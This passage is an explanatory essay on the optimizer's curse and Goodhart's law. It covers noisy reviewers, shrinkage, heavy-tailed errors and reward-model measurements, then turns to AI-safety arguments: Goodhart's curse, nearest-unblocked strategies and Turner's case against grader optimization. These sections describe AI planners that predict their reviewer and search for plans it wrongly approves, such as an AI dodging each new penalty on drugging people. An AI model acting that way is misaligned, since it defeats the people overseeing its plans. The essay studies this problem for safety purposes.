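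When all of a reviewer's scores are equally noisy, choosing the highest-scored plan can make the planner much safer. The reviewer in the base example approves 80% of good plans and 5% of bad ones. Those rates result if the true value of good plans is 0.84 standard deviations of the noise above the pass mark and the true value of bad plans is 1.64 below it. A random approved plan is then bad 0.7% of the time. The highest-scored of ten approved plans is bad only about 0.02% of the time, although its score is still an overestimate.

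### When the ranking itself is wrong

Choosing the plan with the highest score can be worse than choosing at random if the reviewer understands some plans less well than others. Yudkowsky gives an example with five actions that each gain $10, estimated with a standard deviation of $2, and five that each lose $20, estimated with a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are unbiased, but the estimates for the losing actions vary so widely that at least one is usually far too high. A losing action has the highest estimate about 90% of the time, so choosing by the highest estimate loses about $17 on average, compared with $5 for a random choice. With one action of each kind, the losing one has the higher estimate 38% of the time, and with ten of each, a losing action has the highest estimate 99% of the time.

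Unequal noise can have this effect in the base example without changing the reviewer's error rates. Suppose scores for bad plans are three times as noisy as before, and bad plans are also three times as far below the pass mark. The reviewer still passes 5% of them, but some of those now receive very high scores.

| Approved plans | Top-scored plan is bad: equal noise | Top-scored plan is bad: bad plans three times as noisy |
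|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 16% |
| 1 million | under 0.001% | over 99.9% |

A larger search makes the choice safer in the second column and more dangerous in the third. The bad plans in the third column are also worse than those in the second, since their true values are further below the pass mark. (Both columns assume normal errors, and heavier tails could undo the reassuring results in the second.)

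Real reviewers' judgments are probably noisier for some plans than for others. An engineer who has assessed hundreds of concrete bridges can score another one accurately, but may score one made from a new composite far too high or far too low. A planner that takes the highest score from a large pool will often choose one of the plans the reviewer understands least. Denrell and Liu (2012) make a similar point about people in the title of their paper, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*.

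Even when all the new designs are equally hard to judge, the noise is unequal if the planner can also choose to do nothing. Everyone may know quite accurately what will happen if the organisation keeps its existing factory, but the best-looking new design was picked for having the highest of several noisy scores, so its score tends to be too high. As a result, the organisation may build a factory that is worse than the one it has. The critics' argument covers only the choice among the new designs, not the choice between a new design and the old factory.

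### Shrinking scores towards a prior

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the scores, the decision maker sets a *prior*, a probability distribution for the value of plans of this kind. The decision maker then treats each score as noisy evidence and combines it with the prior to get an adjusted score.

If true values and errors are both normal, the adjustment is simple. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the prompts that people give to language models, uses the standard formula:

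adjusted score = *μ* + *b* × (score − *μ*), where *b* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²).

Here *μ* is the average true value of plans, *τ* is the standard deviation of their true values, and *s* is the standard deviation of the error in this score. An accurate score has a *b* near 1 and hardly changes, while a very noisy one has a *b* near 0 and ends up close to *μ*.

For example, suppose that plans are worth 60 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Plan A is a familiar design that scores 75 with an error of 5, and Plan B is an unusual design that scores 85 with an error of 20. Plan A's *b* is 100/125, or 0.8, so its adjusted score is 72. Plan B's *b* is 100/500, or 0.2, so its adjusted score is 65, and the ranking reverses. If a plan is bad whenever its true value is below 60, A has a 0.4% chance of being bad and B has a 29% chance. If both scores had an error of 10, the adjusted scores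 would be 67.5 and 72.5, and B would stay ahead. The critics are right in that case, because shrinking equally noisy scores towards the same average never changes their order.

If the prior and the noise estimates are correct, the winner's adjusted score is no longer too high on average. A plan's adjusted score is the average true value of plans with the same review score and noise level. The planner chooses using only those scores and noise levels, so knowing that a plan won provides no further information about its value.

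The remedy also suggests where to set the pass mark. Hu and Tang show that if proposed changes have an average effect of *m* with standard deviation *τ*, and their measurement errors are independent with standard deviation *s*, a system should accept a change only if its measured gain exceeds −*m* × *s*²/*τ*². For example, if the average change lowers performance by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 4 and a measurement error of 8, the pass mark should be 8 points. Halving the measurement error lowers it to 2. Accepting every change that scores above zero is right only if the average proposal does no harm, but in their experiments only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were improvements.

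But when they calibrated an acceptance rule of this kind on earlier runs, the final results were no better than those from simply keeping whichever version scored higher. One possible reason is that the systems reused the same test tasks in every round. The current version had often been selected partly because of a lucky score on those tasks, and that score may already have made it harder to replace.

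### Errors in the prior

Ben-Haim asks where the necessary distributions would come from. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so for selected results. Organisations that run thousands of similar online experiments can estimate a prior from their records, but a company planning its first factory has few.

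Mahdian, Mao and Wang (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations*, study how to choose when the planner knows the error distributions but has no prior over the true values. They measure a method by its regret on the least favourable set of true values. By this standard, taking the highest score can be arbitrarily worse than the best possible method, even with two options and unbiased errors. This can happen when the errors are lopsided. For example, a reviewer that overrates a type of plan by 1 point 99 times in 100, and underrates it by 99 points the other time, is unbiased, yet almost all its scores for that type are too high. They propose subtracting from each score an offset that depends only on that option's error distribution.

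If the errors are symmetric, the worst-case regret from taking the highest score is within a constant factor of the best possible, even when some scores are much noisier than others. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's example. Without a prior, a planner that ignores very noisy options might miss an extremely valuable one, so every method has a large worst-case regret. The guarantee is also weak in practice, because the factor Mahdian and colleagues prove for any number of options is 57,000.

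Yudkowsky objects that the Bayesian remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect estimates of the noise. If either contains a large flaw somewhere, he expects a search over a very wide range of options to find and exploit it. The adjusted score is also an estimate, so choosing the plan with the highest adjusted score selects for errors in the adjustment.

A variation on the last example shows how this can happen. Plans are worth 60 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the reviewer assumes that its scores all have an error of 5. For one plan in a thousand, the error is really 20. The reviewer can't tell which plans these are, so it shrinks every score toward 60 by the same proportion, which leaves the order unchanged. When the planner takes the best of a thousand plans, it picks a high-error plan only about 5% of the time, and its choice is worth about 88 points on average.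 When it takes the best of a million, it picks a high-error plan over 99% of the time. That plan typically scores about 132, which the adjustment reduces to 118, but its true value averages only about 75, lower than the average of 88 when the planner chose from a thousand.

Shrinkage is still useful despite this objection. In this example, the flaw hardly matters among a thousand plans, and an adjustment that accounts for most of the differences in noise is better than none. *AISC team report*, a group's account of its work on this problem, similarly says that maximizing expected value is always optimal with well-calibrated beliefs, but that in some situations a wrong prior can lead to much worse results.

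A planner can also check the winner without a prior by getting a new score for it. Hu and Tang find that scoring the original and final instructions on 64 tasks not used in the selection removes the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate is still off by about 6 points. In the example with a million plans, a second score for the winner would average about 75 instead of 132 if its error were independent of the first score's error. But if the first score was high because of a blind spot, the same reviewer would probably give another high score.

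## Extremal Goodhart and the tails of reviewer error

So far, we have assumed that the reviewer's error rates stay the same however hard the planner searches. That is realistic if a longer search only turns up more plans of the usual kinds. But a planner that considers a million bridge designs will also come across materials and layouts that the reviewer has never assessed, and error rates measured on ordinary bridges may not apply to them.

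### Noise and broken relationships

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways that selecting for a measure can break its statistical link to the underlying goal. The simplest is *regressional* Goodhart, in which the highest scores tend to contain lucky errors. This is the regression to the mean behind the optimizer's curse, and no measure avoids it entirely, since every measure contains some noise.

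*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds, which can happen even without noise. The remaining two types are causal Goodhart, where someone's intervention breaks the link, and adversarial Goodhart, where another agent with different goals breaks it.

Suppose a reviewer credits a bridge design with $10,000 for every percent of steel it saves. The true benefit of saving *x* percent is $10,000*x* − $200*x*², because thinner parts need more repairs. All the designs the reviewer has seen save 5% or less, and the reviewer's formula overstates their benefit by at most $5,000. The true benefit peaks at $125,000 for a 25% saving and falls to zero at 50%, where the formula still gives $500,000. A planner that ranks designs by this formula will always prefer the thinnest one.

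Manheim and Garrabrant describe two kinds of extremal failure. In *model insufficiency*, the reviewer's model is a simplification that works only in the range where somebody checked it. In a *change in regime*, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. They give the example of instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for.

The remedies for noise don't fix either kind. Scoring a design again with the same formula would give the same result, and shrinking every score towards a common average would leave the thinnest design on top. The organisation has to find out how very thin bridges behave, or keep the search within the range it has tested.

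### Familiar and unfamiliar plans

A mixture of familiar and unfamiliar plans shows how much this can matter when a reviewer only passes or fails plans. Suppose that, as in the base example, 10% of familiar plans are bad, and the reviewer passes 5% of the bad ones and 80% of the good ones. Among unfamiliar plans, half are bad, and the reviewer passes 60% of the bad ones and 80% of the good ones.

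| Unfamiliar share of proposals | Approval rate | False-pass rate | Bad share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.5% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 72.5% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 72.3% | 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 51% | 21% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 60% | 43% |

The share of approved plans that are bad rises about thirtyfold between the first row and the fourth, but the approval rate barely moves, so an organisation that watched only its approval rate would not notice. Unfamiliar plans are riskier because more of them are bad and the reviewer catches a smaller share of the bad ones. Either change alone would have a much smaller effect. If half the plans were bad but the reviewer still caught 95% of the bad ones, 5.9% of approved plans would be bad. If the reviewer caught only 40% of the bad plans but only a tenth of all plans were bad, the figure would be 7.7%.

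These figures are for random choice. A few unfamiliar plans can matter far more when the planner chooses by a criterion such as cost. Suppose that 1% of proposals are unfamiliar and that a new material makes them all cheaper, so that approved unfamiliar plans score two standard deviations better on cost, whether they are good or bad. With a thousand approved plans, the cheapest is unfamiliar about 64% of the time, and the risk that it is bad is a little over a quarter. With a million, the cheapest is almost always unfamiliar, and the risk levels off at 43%. The risk rises because the criterion favours the kind of plan that the reviewer judges badly, even though it doesn't favour bad plans over good ones of the same kind.

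If the reviewer can at least recognise unfamiliar plans, it can send them to a specialist or reject them all. Rejecting them brings the risk back to 0.7%. This loses few good plans when 1% of proposals are unfamiliar, but when half are, it rejects 200 of the 560 good plans that would otherwise have passed in every thousand proposals.

### Two theorems about raising the bar

Another response is to raise the pass mark. Whether this works depends on how often the reviewer makes very large errors. A plan's score is *V* + *X*, where *V* is its true value and *X* is the reviewer's error. If the planner picks at random among the plans that score at least *t*, the average value of its pick is E[*V* | *V* + *X* ≥ *t*]. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two theorems about this average as *t* rises, both assuming that the error is independent of the value.

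Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous. It has two main conditions:

- If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent errors, P(*X*₁ + *X*₂ > *x*) ÷ P(*X* > *x*) approaches 2 as *x* grows. In other words, when two errors have a huge sum, it is almost always because one of them is huge.
- For some *p* > 1, *t*^*p* × P(*V* > *t*) ÷ P(*X* > *t*) approaches 0. Very high true values must be sufficiently rarer than very large errors.

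If *V* also has a finite mean, E[*V* | *V* + *X* ≥ *t*] approaches E[*V*] as *t* grows. With a high enough bar, the plans that pass are on average about as good as plans picked without review.

Theorem 6 covers light-tailed errors, for which P(*X* > *t* + 1) ÷ P(*X* > *t*) approaches 0 as *t* grows. When *t* is large, an error above *t* therefore rarely exceeds *t* + 1. If *V* also has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average value of passing plans grows without limit as the bar rises.

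Both results depend on how much a better plan's extra value helps it pass. Compare a plan worth 0 with one worth 2. To clear a bar of 10, the first needs an error of at least 10 and the second an error of at least 8. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the second plan is about 80 million times as likely to pass. If the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, the second plan is only about twice as likely to pass, and at a bar of 100 it is only 6% more likely. With a bar that high, nearly every plan that passes has an enormous error, and plans of all values are about equally likely to get one.

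Exponential errors don't meet the conditions of either theorem. If they have a mean of 1, a plan worth 2 more than another is *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely to clear any high bar. When true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average true value of passing plans levels off at 1 as the bar rises.

### A stricter reviewer in the base example

The same contrast appears when plans are either good or bad, with all good plans having one true value and all bad plans another. In the next table, both reviewers start with the error rates of the base example and then raise their pass marks. One reviewer's errors are normally distributed, and the other's follow Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of an error above *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*³ for large *x*.

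| Share of good plans that pass | Bad share of approvals: normal errors | Bad share of approvals: heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.004% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.0008% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 4.6% |

When reviewer errors are heavy-tailed, raising the pass mark moderately reduces the risk of a bad plan a little, but raising it further pushes the risk back up towards 10%, the share of bad plans before any review. Dorner and colleagues' result about the ROC curve gives the same limit, because good and bad plans become equally likely to reach the highest scores, so the curve starts with a slope of 1.

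Only a planner that considers many plans can use the strictest marks. In the last row, the reviewer approves about one plan in a thousand, so a team that draws up 20 plans would usually have nothing to carry out. The danger therefore grows as the planner considers more plans, because it can then practically demand higher scores.

Taking the highest score from a large pool has a similar effect. Kwa and colleagues simulated this with up to 65,536 candidates, drawing values and errors from various distributions. The errors usually had half the standard deviation of the values. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising as the pool grew. In five of six combinations with lognormal or *t*-distributed errors, the winner's true value rose at first, then began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 candidates. In the sixth, it peaked near 100,000. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy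 distribution, selection never did noticeably better than chance.

The tail also determines how quickly the largest error grows with the number of plans. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies errors whose chance of exceeding *x* falls roughly like *e*^(−*x*^*θ*), where a smaller *θ* means a heavier tail. The largest of *n* such errors grows in proportion to (log *n*)^(1/*θ*). Going from a thousand plans to a million doubles log *n*, so the largest error roughly doubles when *θ* is 1 and roughly quadruples when *θ* is 1/2.

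### Repeated tests

In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a version of this result in a model of competing firms that are either skilled or unskilled. Half the firms are skilled at first. Each firm's performance is its skill plus a random amount of luck that it keeps for life, and new firms replace the worst-performing 10% in every period. With normally distributed luck, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. With luck from a very heavy-tailed distribution, the share rises for a while and then falls back to nearly 50%, so firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

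Denrell and colleagues prove that, as the performance threshold rises, the share of skilled firms above it returns to its starting value if and only if luck is *long-tailed*. A random variable *X* is long-tailed if P(*X* > *c* + *y*) ÷ P(*X* > *c*) approaches 1 as *c* grows, for every positive *y*. Lognormal and Pareto distributions, which are common models of costs and losses, are long-tailed.

If luck is instead new in every period, each round is an independent test, and the share of skilled firms rises whatever the shape of the tail. Independent reviews of a plan work the same way. In the base example, two independent reviews at the original mark pass 64% of good plans, and about 0.04% of the plans that pass both are bad. If a single reviewer with heavy-tailed errors raises its mark until it passes the same 64% of good plans, about 0.5% of the plans it passes are bad, more than ten times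 the share with two reviews.

This requires fresh errors in the second review. Denrell and colleagues also simulated firms that add new luck to their old luck each period, and the share of skilled firms still eventually fell if each round eliminated enough firms. A second reviewer who reads the first one's report may similarly add new errors to the first one's errors.

Repeating a test is also less useful if the planner reports only the best result. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show that an evaluator can learn more from the highest of several results than from a single result if the noise is normal, but less if it is exponential. The highest of ten normal errors varies less than a single error, with a standard deviation of 0.59 instead of 1, so an evaluator who knows about the selection can subtract most of the exaggeration. For exponential errors, taking the highest of ten raises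 the standard deviation from 1 to 1.24.

### Measurements of reward models

Most organisations don't know how heavy the tails of their reviewers' errors are. The available measurements come mainly from *reward models*, AI models that score other models' answers as a stand-in for human judgement.

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two fairly small open reward models, one from OpenAssistant and one called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each, and with Starling they also scored 16,000 strings written by a language model. OpenAssistant's scores for random text and Starling's scores for the language model's text both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random text had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but were still consistent with a light-tailed one. They also ran an automated search for text that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring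 text it found scored 2.24, while the language model's own output averaged 0.33. The error is not enormous, but they point out that their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

Later work is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues say that common open reward models still often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a model to find text that a reward model would overrate, the scores had a heavier upper tail. The tail measured on ordinary plans may therefore be a poor guide to the tail among plans that an intensive search finds.

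Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, measured tails separately for 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers to each, and found that they ranged from light to heavy. However, they use "heavy" differently, to mean that high scores are common. Their scores have a maximum of 1, and the chance of scoring within *u* of that maximum is about *u*^(1/*κ*), where a larger *κ* means a heavier tail. With *κ* at 0.5, one answer in 100 scores above 0.9, and with *κ* at 0.2 only one in 100,000 does. The finding therefore doesn't show that these reward models make rare, enormous errors. It does suggest that one measurement averaged over many tasks can hide large differences between them. The paper adds that its estimates become unreliable with fewer than about 50 answers, which is more plans than many human reviewers see for a single project.

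All three studies measured the tails of scores, but the theorems concern the tails of errors, which nobody can observe without knowing the true values. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, since two heavy-tailed quantities would have to cancel out for their sum to be light-tailed. This is plausible if the scores are on the same scale as value, but a reward model's scale is largely arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues, for example, made scores heavy-tailed by raising their size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping the sign. That changes the tail but leaves every plan in the same order, so a planner that takes the top-scored plan makes the same choice. It is more useful to measure how many of the plans with the very highest scores turn out to be bad.

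### When errors depend on the plan

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of value. They think this dependence may explain why other researchers have found that selecting strongly for high reward-model scores lowers quality even though the scores look light-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a formal account that does not assume independence, but both theorems about the pass mark require independence.

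*Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a counterexample in which the conclusion of Theorem 6 fails even though the reviewer's errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. True values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reviewer scores plans worth more than 1 or less than −1 perfectly, and scores the mediocre plans in between with a normal error whose standard deviation is 2. As the bar for approval rises, almost every plan that clears it is mediocre, because an error of 5 on a mediocre plan is far more common than a plan worth 5. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the approved plans' average value. The limit should be 1, because the best of the mediocre plans need slightly smaller errors to pass, but with either limit, a high enough bar selects almost no excellent plans.

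The mixture of familiar and unfamiliar plans breaks independence in the same way. Suppose again that 1% of proposals are unfamiliar, that all errors are normally distributed, and that errors on unfamiliar plans have three times the standard deviation of errors on familiar ones. At the original mark, 1.1% of approved plans are bad. Raising the mark by one standard deviation of the familiar errors lowers this to 0.7%, but raising it by two gives 1.5%, by three 6.7% and by four 24%. The stricter mark removes nearly all the familiar plans, including good ones, so more of the plans that pass are unfamiliar ones, whose scores vary more. The share of approved plans that are bad peaks at about 28% and then slowly declines, as Theorem 6 would suggest for unfamiliar plans alone, but by then the reviewer rejects more than 99.8% of proposals.

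In this example, setting separate pass marks for the two kinds of plan would be better than raising a single one. Raising the mark only for familiar plans would make those that pass safer without changing how many unfamiliar plans get through. The organisation could then decide how much risk to accept from the unfamiliar plans.

The theorems don't apply directly to a reviewer that gives no scores, because it has no pass mark to raise. They don't strictly apply to a score out of 100 either, because the pass mark can't go above 100. At that limit, the risk depends on which plans get full marks. Suppose the reviewer gives full marks to 2% of good plans and to the 1% of bad ones that look perfect because their flaws lie in its blind spots. If 10% of submitted plans are bad, 5.3% of the plans with full marks are bad, compared with 0.7% of those that pass at the ordinary mark. If an organisation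 accepted only plans with full marks, each plan it accepted would therefore be more than seven times as likely to be bad.

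## Arguments about planners that can predict their reviewer

Most planners in the examples so far draft plans without knowing which flaws the reviewer will miss. Real planners usually know something about their reviewers. A contractor who has dealt with the same building inspector for ten years may know that she checks all the wiring but never goes up on the roof.

### What prediction is worth

Suppose a planner knows many shortcuts, each of which would make a plan bad. The reviewer would miss 50 out of every 1,000 shortcuts, which matches the 5% false-pass rate in the base example. Before drafting anything, the planner guesses which shortcuts the reviewer will miss. It correctly picks 40 of the 50, but also picks 60 that the reviewer would catch. If every plan it drafts uses one of these 100 shortcuts, 40% of its plans are false passes.

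The last column of this table shows how many plans the planner in the base example would need for the same chance of at least one false pass.

| Planner | Chance that each plan is a false pass | Chance of at least one in 10 plans | Base-example plans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 0.5% | 4.9% | 10 |
| Cuts a random corner in every plan | 5% | 40% | about 100 |
| Cuts corners and predicts the reviewer roughly | 40% | 99% | about 1,000 |
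| Cuts corners and predicts the reviewer well (45 right, 5 wrong) | 90% | over 99.99% | about 4,600 |

Ten plans from the planner in the third row are as dangerous as a thousand from the planner in the first. The third planner cuts a corner in every plan, which makes each plan ten times as likely to be a false pass, and its rough prediction of the reviewer raises that chance another eightfold. The upper bound on risk (the number of plans times the chance that a single plan is a false pass) is already 80% with two plans, so limiting the number of plans gives hardly any protection against this planner.

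Another planner might be able to predict the reviewer's verdict on a plan only after drafting it. It still has to draft as many plans as before, but it can discard the ones it expects the reviewer to reject. The reviewer may see three submissions without learning that the planner drafted hundreds.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses developers who use a "helper" model to train or check a main AI system. The essay argues that the main system is more likely to exploit the helper's mistakes if it has more computing power to develop an exploit, or if it has situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances). Either could make each plan more dangerous even if the number of plans stays the same.

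### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Suppose people have true values *V* and give a planner a measure *U* that they hope matches *V*. Because of the optimizer's curse, a planner that looks for the highest *U* will tend to find plans for which *U* is far above *V*, even if it has no harmful intent. The same tendency arises when a planner repeatedly adjusts one plan to raise its score instead of comparing many finished plans.

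Yudkowsky expects the problem to get worse as planners become more capable, since a wider search can find smaller loopholes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* similarly warns that a function for judging whether an action looks good may be right almost every time on natural inputs and still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones.

One possible remedy is a planner that treats *U* as an uncertain estimate and avoids plans whose value it is unsure of. Yudkowsky answers with an AI whose programmers define human values by some formal property of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it takes people's objections to its plans into account. Later it scans a brain in detail and becomes certain that the best plan under this definition is to give everyone heroin. People's protests now give it no further information about the definition. The definition was wrong from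 the start, and the AI avoided the mistake only while it knew little about brains.

Something similar can happen with an ordinary reviewer. A contractor who doesn't know exactly what the inspector will accept has a reason to build with a safety margin. As he learns what passes, he can trim the margin until the building is only as safe as the inspector's checks require.

Yudkowsky admits in the article that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. He gives two reasons to think that it doesn't always apply. First, picking the highest score works well when the score and the true value are jointly normal. Second, an AI that maximized smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiling faces, which involve no happiness, but one that maximized human happiness would still produce more smiles than usual. Kwa and colleagues have since proved theorems about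 heavy and light tails that give precise conditions for errors that are independent of value. A planner that predicts its reviewer violates that assumption, because it deliberately looks for plans with large errors. Goodhart's curse is a plausible tendency for such planners, but the argument doesn't establish how often it occurs.

### Rejected plans and their neighbours

Yudkowsky's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, is about what happens after a reviewer catches a bad plan. If a planner favours a plan for its consequences and somebody forbids it, the next-best choice may be a very similar plan that narrowly avoids the prohibition.

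In the article's main example, an AI's goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish, but as it becomes more capable it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for this, and it switches to cocaine. They penalize every known drug, and it considers inventing a new one. When they penalize the AI for forcibly drugging anyone, it considers building a separate machine to do so, then paying people to do it, and then running an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After each correction the AI behaves well until its range of options grows again.

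The same pattern can arise when a factory team carries out the cheapest plan that passes review. Its cheapest sound plan is to treat the factory's wastewater, which costs $50 million.

In the first round, the team proposes piping the untreated waste into a river, for $47 million. The reviewer rejects this and adds a rule against discharging untreated waste into the river. In the second round, the cheapest plan that obeys the rule puts the waste in an unlined pond on the riverbank, for $47.2 million. The reviewer realises the pond will leak and forbids storing or releasing untreated waste anywhere on the site. In the third round, the team finds a haulage firm that will take the waste away, for $47.5 million in total. This plan breaks no rule, and the reviewer approves it. But the firm charges too little to cover treatment and empties its lorries into the same river.

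The two rejections added only $500,000 to the cost, while the sound plan would have added another $2.5 million. The team may not even have known what the haulage firm would do.

A low false-pass rate gives little protection when there are many such variants. If 20 bad variants are cheaper than the best sound plan, and the reviewer has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one passes before the team gets to the sound plan is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If each objection also rules out half of the remaining variants, the reviewer has to judge only four or five, and the risk falls to about 20%.

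Arbital gives three conditions for the problem. The planner must be searching for something that both the forbidden plan and its neighbours would achieve, there must be too many options for anyone to list all the neighbours, and it must be the case that nobody has specified exactly what makes a plan good. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because someone who bans the centre square can check that no other square is equivalent to it. Chess fails the third, because a program can recognise a win exactly. Factory design meets all three. The article also notes that people often respond to a new law by finding something close to the old practice that is barely legal.

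It suggests instead approving plans only from categories already known to be acceptable. For example, the reviewer could require one of four proven treatment methods instead of adding to a list of forbidden ways to dump waste. This would have stopped the haulage plan, but it would also have stopped a better method that nobody had tried.

In a discussion below the article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano largely agrees with the argument. But he doubts that sensible developers would build a system that maximizes something while avoiding a list of forbidden methods, because such a design looks hopeless for many reasons. Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI systems will search for the maximum of something over a rich set of options, and he suspects that this is where he and Christiano disagree. The factory team shows that people can create this combination of maximizing and forbidding without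 designing it, by ranking plans on cost and rejecting those with visible problems.

### Turner's argument about graders

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Alex Turner and Garrett Baker extend the argument to an AI made up of an *actor* that proposes plans and a *grader* that evaluates them. They use the term *grader optimization* for designs in which the actor's main or only aim is a high grade. If developers want diamonds and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce, the actor aims for high estimates rather than for diamonds. It therefore has a reason to look for *adversarial inputs*, which are plans that the grader mistakenly grades highly.

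They illustrate this with two imaginary children. A mother wants her child to work hard and behave well. One version of the child, "value-child", cares about those things themselves, while the other, "evaluation-child", cares about doing what his mother would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour. At first they act alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that she unconsciously rates a plan higher if it involves spending time near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. As he gets much smarter, he finds stranger flaws in her judgement, until his plans no longer have anything to do with school. Value-child has no reason to look for such flaws.

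The same problem affects an AI that grades every possible plan and takes the best. In one of Turner and Baker's examples, a group of enhanced humans spends 5,000 years evaluating each plan. Among so many plans, Turner and Baker expect at least one to impair the judges' thinking so badly that the judges stop early and write down an enormous score. Turner and Baker also doubt that improving the actor and the grader together would help. Evaluating a plan is usually easier than producing one, but perhaps not when the producer knows how the evaluator works and designs the plan to fool it.

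In a follow-up essay, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. He makes exceptions for a grader that accepts only a few plans specified in advance, which leaves nothing to exploit, and for an actor with only a small set of possible actions, where the problem should be mild.

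The argument makes it very plausible that some plan would fool almost any grader, but it is less clear how easily a planner could find one. With ten options at each of 30 steps, there are 10^30 possible plans. If only one of them fools the grader, a planner that tries a billion at random has one chance in 10^21 of finding it. Searching every plan would find it, but no real planner can do that. The practical danger comes from a planner that can work out where the grader fails, as evaluation-child does when he studies his mother. Turner's percentages are estimates of his own confidence, and neither essay measures how quickly actual planners learn where a grader fails.

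### Replies to Turner

The computer engineer Wei Dai replies that useful planning may require searching for the highest-rated plan. Dai argues that an AI that avoids this search would lose to an equally well-resourced AI that uses it, which could make safe systems uncompetitive. Turner answers that searching through every plan is wasteful, because the planner must also work to protect its judgement from the worst plans it finds. He says that he rarely considers more than three plans, and that most of the work is thinking of good candidates. In the follow-up essay, Turner distinguishes grader optimization from ordinary planning. A person who grades a few plans and picks the best is using the grades to get something else, not trying to get the highest possible grade.

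Dai objected that a planner that ignores most plans still picks the best of those that remain, and that people who search in this modest way still fall for scams and join cults. To match what a whole society can work out, an AI might need to search as much as the society does, and so might encounter just as many dangerous ideas.

One compromise is to limit how hard the planner selects. A *quantilizer* chooses at random from, say, the top tenth of the plans that some ordinary source generates. In the base example, 0.69% of approved plans are bad. Even if all of the bad plans rank in the top tenth, the chance of choosing one is at most 6.9%, however many plans there are. Turner and Baker object that somebody must choose the source and the cutoff, which matters a great deal when the planner can predict the reviewer. If the planner generates its own pool and 40% of the approved plans are false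 passes, the false passes could fill the entire top tenth.

In another reply, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo drew an analogy with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Dai added that its funders consider many proposals, some possibly written to exploit them, but that they try to make their evaluations harder to fool and nobody says their work is doomed. Turner agrees that funders should guard against being fooled, since the world already contains people who seek status and power. But he says somebody designing a system from scratch would be foolish to add applicants who care only about funders' ratings.

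The grant-making example weakens the claim that any reviewer facing an equally intelligent planner is bound to fail. But most grant applicants also want their projects to succeed, have reputations to protect and apply only occasionally. An AI planner that optimised only for approval and could practise against a copy of its reviewer would be a much harder test for the reviewer.

The third reply is that a reflective planner would avoid search methods that it expects to mislead it. Charles Foster points out that Turner and Baker's exhaustive planner predicts what would happen if it carried out a particular plan, but not what would happen if it used a particular method to generate plans. If it also evaluated its methods, it would predict that grading every possible plan is likely to produce one that fools the grader, and it would use a different method.

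Turner makes a similar argument in a dialogue with an imagined Yudkowsky, drafted in August 2022. In one example, a raffle winner can choose a book worth 10 points, estimated with a standard deviation of 1, or one of many widgets worth 1 point each, estimated with a standard deviation of 4. With 100 widgets, a winner who takes the prize with the highest estimate gets a widget about 68% of the time. A winner who knows how noisy the widget estimates are can take the book instead. Turner says he would not choose a way of improving himself by rating an enormous number of options, because he already knows this is a bad procedure.

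This is a good reply for a planner whose goal is the book. But if the planner's goal is the highest estimate, a wildly overrated widget meets that goal, and reflection gives it no reason to stop looking for one. A planner can also be careful about its own mistakes without caring about the reviewer's. It might regard something the reviewer would call a trick as a clever solution.

### What the planner wants

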